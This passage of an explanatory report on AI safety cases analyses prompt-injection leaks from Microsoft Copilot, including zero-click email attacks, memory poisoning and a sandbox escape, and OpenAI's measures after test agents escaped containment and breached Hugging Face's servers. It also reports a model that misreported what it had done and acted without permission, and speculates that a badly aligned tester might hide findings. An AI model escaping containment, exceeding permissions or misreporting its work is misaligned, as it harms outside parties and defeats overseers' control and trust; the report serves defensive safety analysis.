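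Keeping out untrusted text limits the assistant more. Reddy and Gujral suggest answering from internal sources by default and using outside emails only when the user asks for them. The assistant might then miss a customer's latest message when someone asks about that customer's project. The rule also depends on knowing where text came from. If a colleague copies a supplier's email containing an attack into an internal report, the attacker's text gets an internal label unless the label of its original source stays with it.

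The third option is to let the assistant read outside text but not private files. It could summarise a stranger's email safely, but it couldn't compare a supplier's new quote with existing contracts, which is the kind of job people want an office assistant for.

A developer can also keep all three ingredients and separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text with tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. They call this a hard separation, but it works only if the model obeys, so the developer is back to testing how often it does. A design with a firmer boundary would work like this:

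1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan.
2. A second model reads the outside text. It has no tools or private files, and can return only the type of item the plan asks for, such as a date.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go.

If an employee asks the assistant to copy a delivery date from a supplier's email into a calendar, a malicious email could supply a false date. It couldn't add a step that sends the company's contracts to the supplier, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. This also makes the assistant less flexible. A request such as "deal with whatever this customer needs" can't be fully planned until someone reads the customer's email, so the user would have to approve each new step or do the work without the assistant.

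Published accounts of EchoLeak mention that defences can make an assistant less useful, but don't measure by how much. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that restricting outside email reduces what Copilot can do, and leave open how to enforce security guarantees without making assistants much less useful. Their comparison of defences is also only theoretical. One passage mentions "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if outside emails never inform answers about internal projects, yet their table marks the same defence as failing to stop the zero-click leak. A developer could measure the loss of usefulness by running an assistant on harmless work with and without the restriction. Some of the about 2,800 non-attack tasks in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues could be used for this.

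### When a closed channel turns out to be open

A design argument still depends on the software working as designed, as VaultGemma's proof depends on Google's code. Two later Copilot leaks, both of which Microsoft has patched, show how hard that is to achieve. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a 2026 attack that sent data out through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, after a user clicked a malicious link. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, which also used malicious links and planted false material in the assistant's lasting memory.

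On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Copilot under the name ReLeak. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that a prepared email was again enough to trigger a leak once Copilot retrieved it. One leak used Bing in a similar way to SearchLeak, but without the click. Another worked through Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file, so a reviewer who watched only the chat window would have missed the leak.

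The third leak poses the biggest problem for a safety argument based on the system's design. Copilot can run small programs in an isolated environment, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly. A safety case that cited the documentation as evidence would have been wrong, although its reasoning from "no network traffic" to "no leak by this route" was sound. Better evidence would have come from having outsiders try to get data out of the isolated environment, and repeating the test whenever Microsoft added a feature.

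Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August and released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato had used AI agents, under human direction, to write test attacks, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, so a developer that relies on testing can't assume that a skilled person will need months to find the next email attack that works.

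## OpenAI's safety cases for training and release after July 2026

OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to contain AI agents it was testing, as Microsoft did to keep Copilot's data from leaking. In July 2026, some of the agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They were trying to complete the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

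The harm happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it. OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for training and set up reviews at three stages of a model's life. It does not appear to have published a completed safety case.

### Why release day was too late

OpenAI's rules already covered some risks before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical", the level above "High", whether or not the company plans to release it. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied mainly to models already in use outside the company.

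OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for going further: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimates that, among the new precautions, monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

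OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access.

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues had already proposed safety cases for decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy it, and the York diagram has a development stage. However, in the York diagram training matters mostly as the source of a dangerous product, whereas OpenAI also has to argue that the training run itself will not hurt anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development.

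### Three claims about a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

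The guidelines have three pillars. The Indian Express lists measures under each, which fit fairly naturally into a table of claims and evidence.

| Claim | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Alignment: training does not teach the model to misbehave | Reviews of training data by people and AI agents; grading that penalises cheating; checks on how often the model recognises a test, with limits that block the run |
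| Containment: a model that misbehaves cannot reach outside systems | Red-teaming of the test environments and the infrastructure around them, using partly trained versions of the model |
| Monitoring: staff can stop misbehaviour before it does harm | Live monitoring, urgent alerts, automatic pauses and tamper-proof records |

The alignment claim is a trustworthiness argument, and the other two are arguments about controls. But most of the evidence consists of good practices, and a developer could follow all of them without knowing whether a run was safe enough. Red-teaming a test environment is evidence of containment only if the developer also reports how hard the red team tried and what it found.

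OpenAI's operational guidelines add some of the safeguards that a checklist lacks. Staff should record dissent in "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the training run has gone wrong and ask why. This is a useful check on people who want the run to go ahead. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should approve the run, and the team should be able to pause it or return to an earlier version of the model.

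The blogger thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion, because a strong test environment could otherwise hide that the model inside it was badly aligned.

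The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they concern what a model does against its developer's wishes. A perfectly obedient model could satisfy all three claims and still help a user who asked for help making a weapon. A developer would therefore need a separate argument about CBRN misuse before release.

### The three stages and who decides

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says OpenAI has introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. OpenAI also divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one.

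| Stage | Setting | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments; frontier training has no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External use | Work by people and organisations outside the company | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |

Once a model moves to internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, their workplace messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. At this stage OpenAI concentrates on preventing models from bypassing restrictions or sending sensitive data to unauthorised places. The data at risk are much like those in the Copilot leaks, but here the model itself could initiate the leak.

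In each review, OpenAI assesses whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear how many decisions either body sees. As with gpt-oss, the advisory group can only advise OpenAI's leadership, and no outsider has a vote at any stage.

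Reviewers also have to rely on evidence from a more restricted setting than the one they are approving. A model that behaves well without internet access may behave differently once it has access, as OpenAI's long-running model did when employees started using it. Moving in small steps limits the damage from a wrong decision, but reviewers must still approve each step before they can see how the model behaves after it.

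### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested its improved monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

That would probably have left enough time to stop them. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. IT之家 reports that a newer system can stop further output within 35 seconds of the order. The whole response might therefore take a little over an hour. But more capable agents may work much faster than the July group, so a safety case shouldn't assume the next attack will also take more than a day.

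A replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the incident when it improved the system, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour in response to new safeguards. A better test would use an attack that the system's designers had never seen. OpenAI has worked with METR on a similar exercise, a stress test of its monitoring.

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited, unplanned access to the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

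This is better evidence for the monitoring claim than the replay, but it is only one event. Even a system that caught only 5% of escapes could have caught this one. Any other escapes the system missed might not be in the record.

The same event is evidence that containment failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced new controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet. A safety case for the September run that cited those controls would have included a false claim, even though monitoring limited the consequences. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research systems. These tests should find many weaknesses, but the next model may be better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers, and a badly aligned tester might not report everything it found.

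These two incidents may also be unrepresentative. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If that is roughly right, a reviewer should ask how quickly the company detected the other incidents.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

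In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model from those in the 11-day halt. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

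The test result led OpenAI to cancel the release, and a release test means little if no result could do that. The decision may not have been very hard, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because the new model would not have been good for users. A decision about a model that customers badly wanted, made while a competitor was ahead, would show more about how firmly OpenAI applies its tests.

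Jain also described the problem as a decline from the previous model. A decline is a good reason to reject the new model, but it does not show that the previous one was safe enough. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had the same weakness.

The distinction matters because alignment tests seem better at ranking models than at predicting how often they will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from 3 December, reports a study of models that tend to reason about the test they are taking. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A ranking was enough for OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, but a safety case for approving a model needs some idea of the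 actual failure rate.

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI's December post describes tests from its newer GPT-6.2 system cards that check for misleading users and exceeding permissions. The results would be more convincing if the tests included situations that OpenAI had not used to correct the earlier failures.

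Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agrees with the decision and compares releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He points out that tests of one agent can't always predict how a group will behave. A safety case would therefore need to specify how many copies of the model may work together, as the Hugging Face incident shows.

### What the outside assessors can see

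Barez welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight. Altman had already promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to complement its safety cases. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
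| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests, including safety-case documents | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This assessment is closer to a safety case than the September guidelines are, because an outsider could find that one of the claims is false and say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

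The assessors have much deeper access than the gpt-oss reviewers had, but much less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees may know about evidence that the safety case leaves out. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

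thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is a serious omission for staged reviews, whose value depends on the company actually holding them and acting on the results. Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI replies to its critics that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

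### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may write those standards themselves. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

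李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre.

Such a body could help with one of the main weaknesses of AI safety cases, that each developer decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has separately asked for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence. A common standard would at least make it harder for a company to change its test after seeing the result.

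Independence would be harder to achieve. SAFA's possible scientific advisers reportedly include the head of METR, which is already assessing OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, while the companies plan to launch SAFA without the government oversight they first sought.

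Coverage would also be incomplete, because the planners do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to join the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA's rules could shut out competitors, especially open-model developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The published plans also do not mention any power to block a release, so a developer whose safety case failed SAFA's standard might still be free to release its system.
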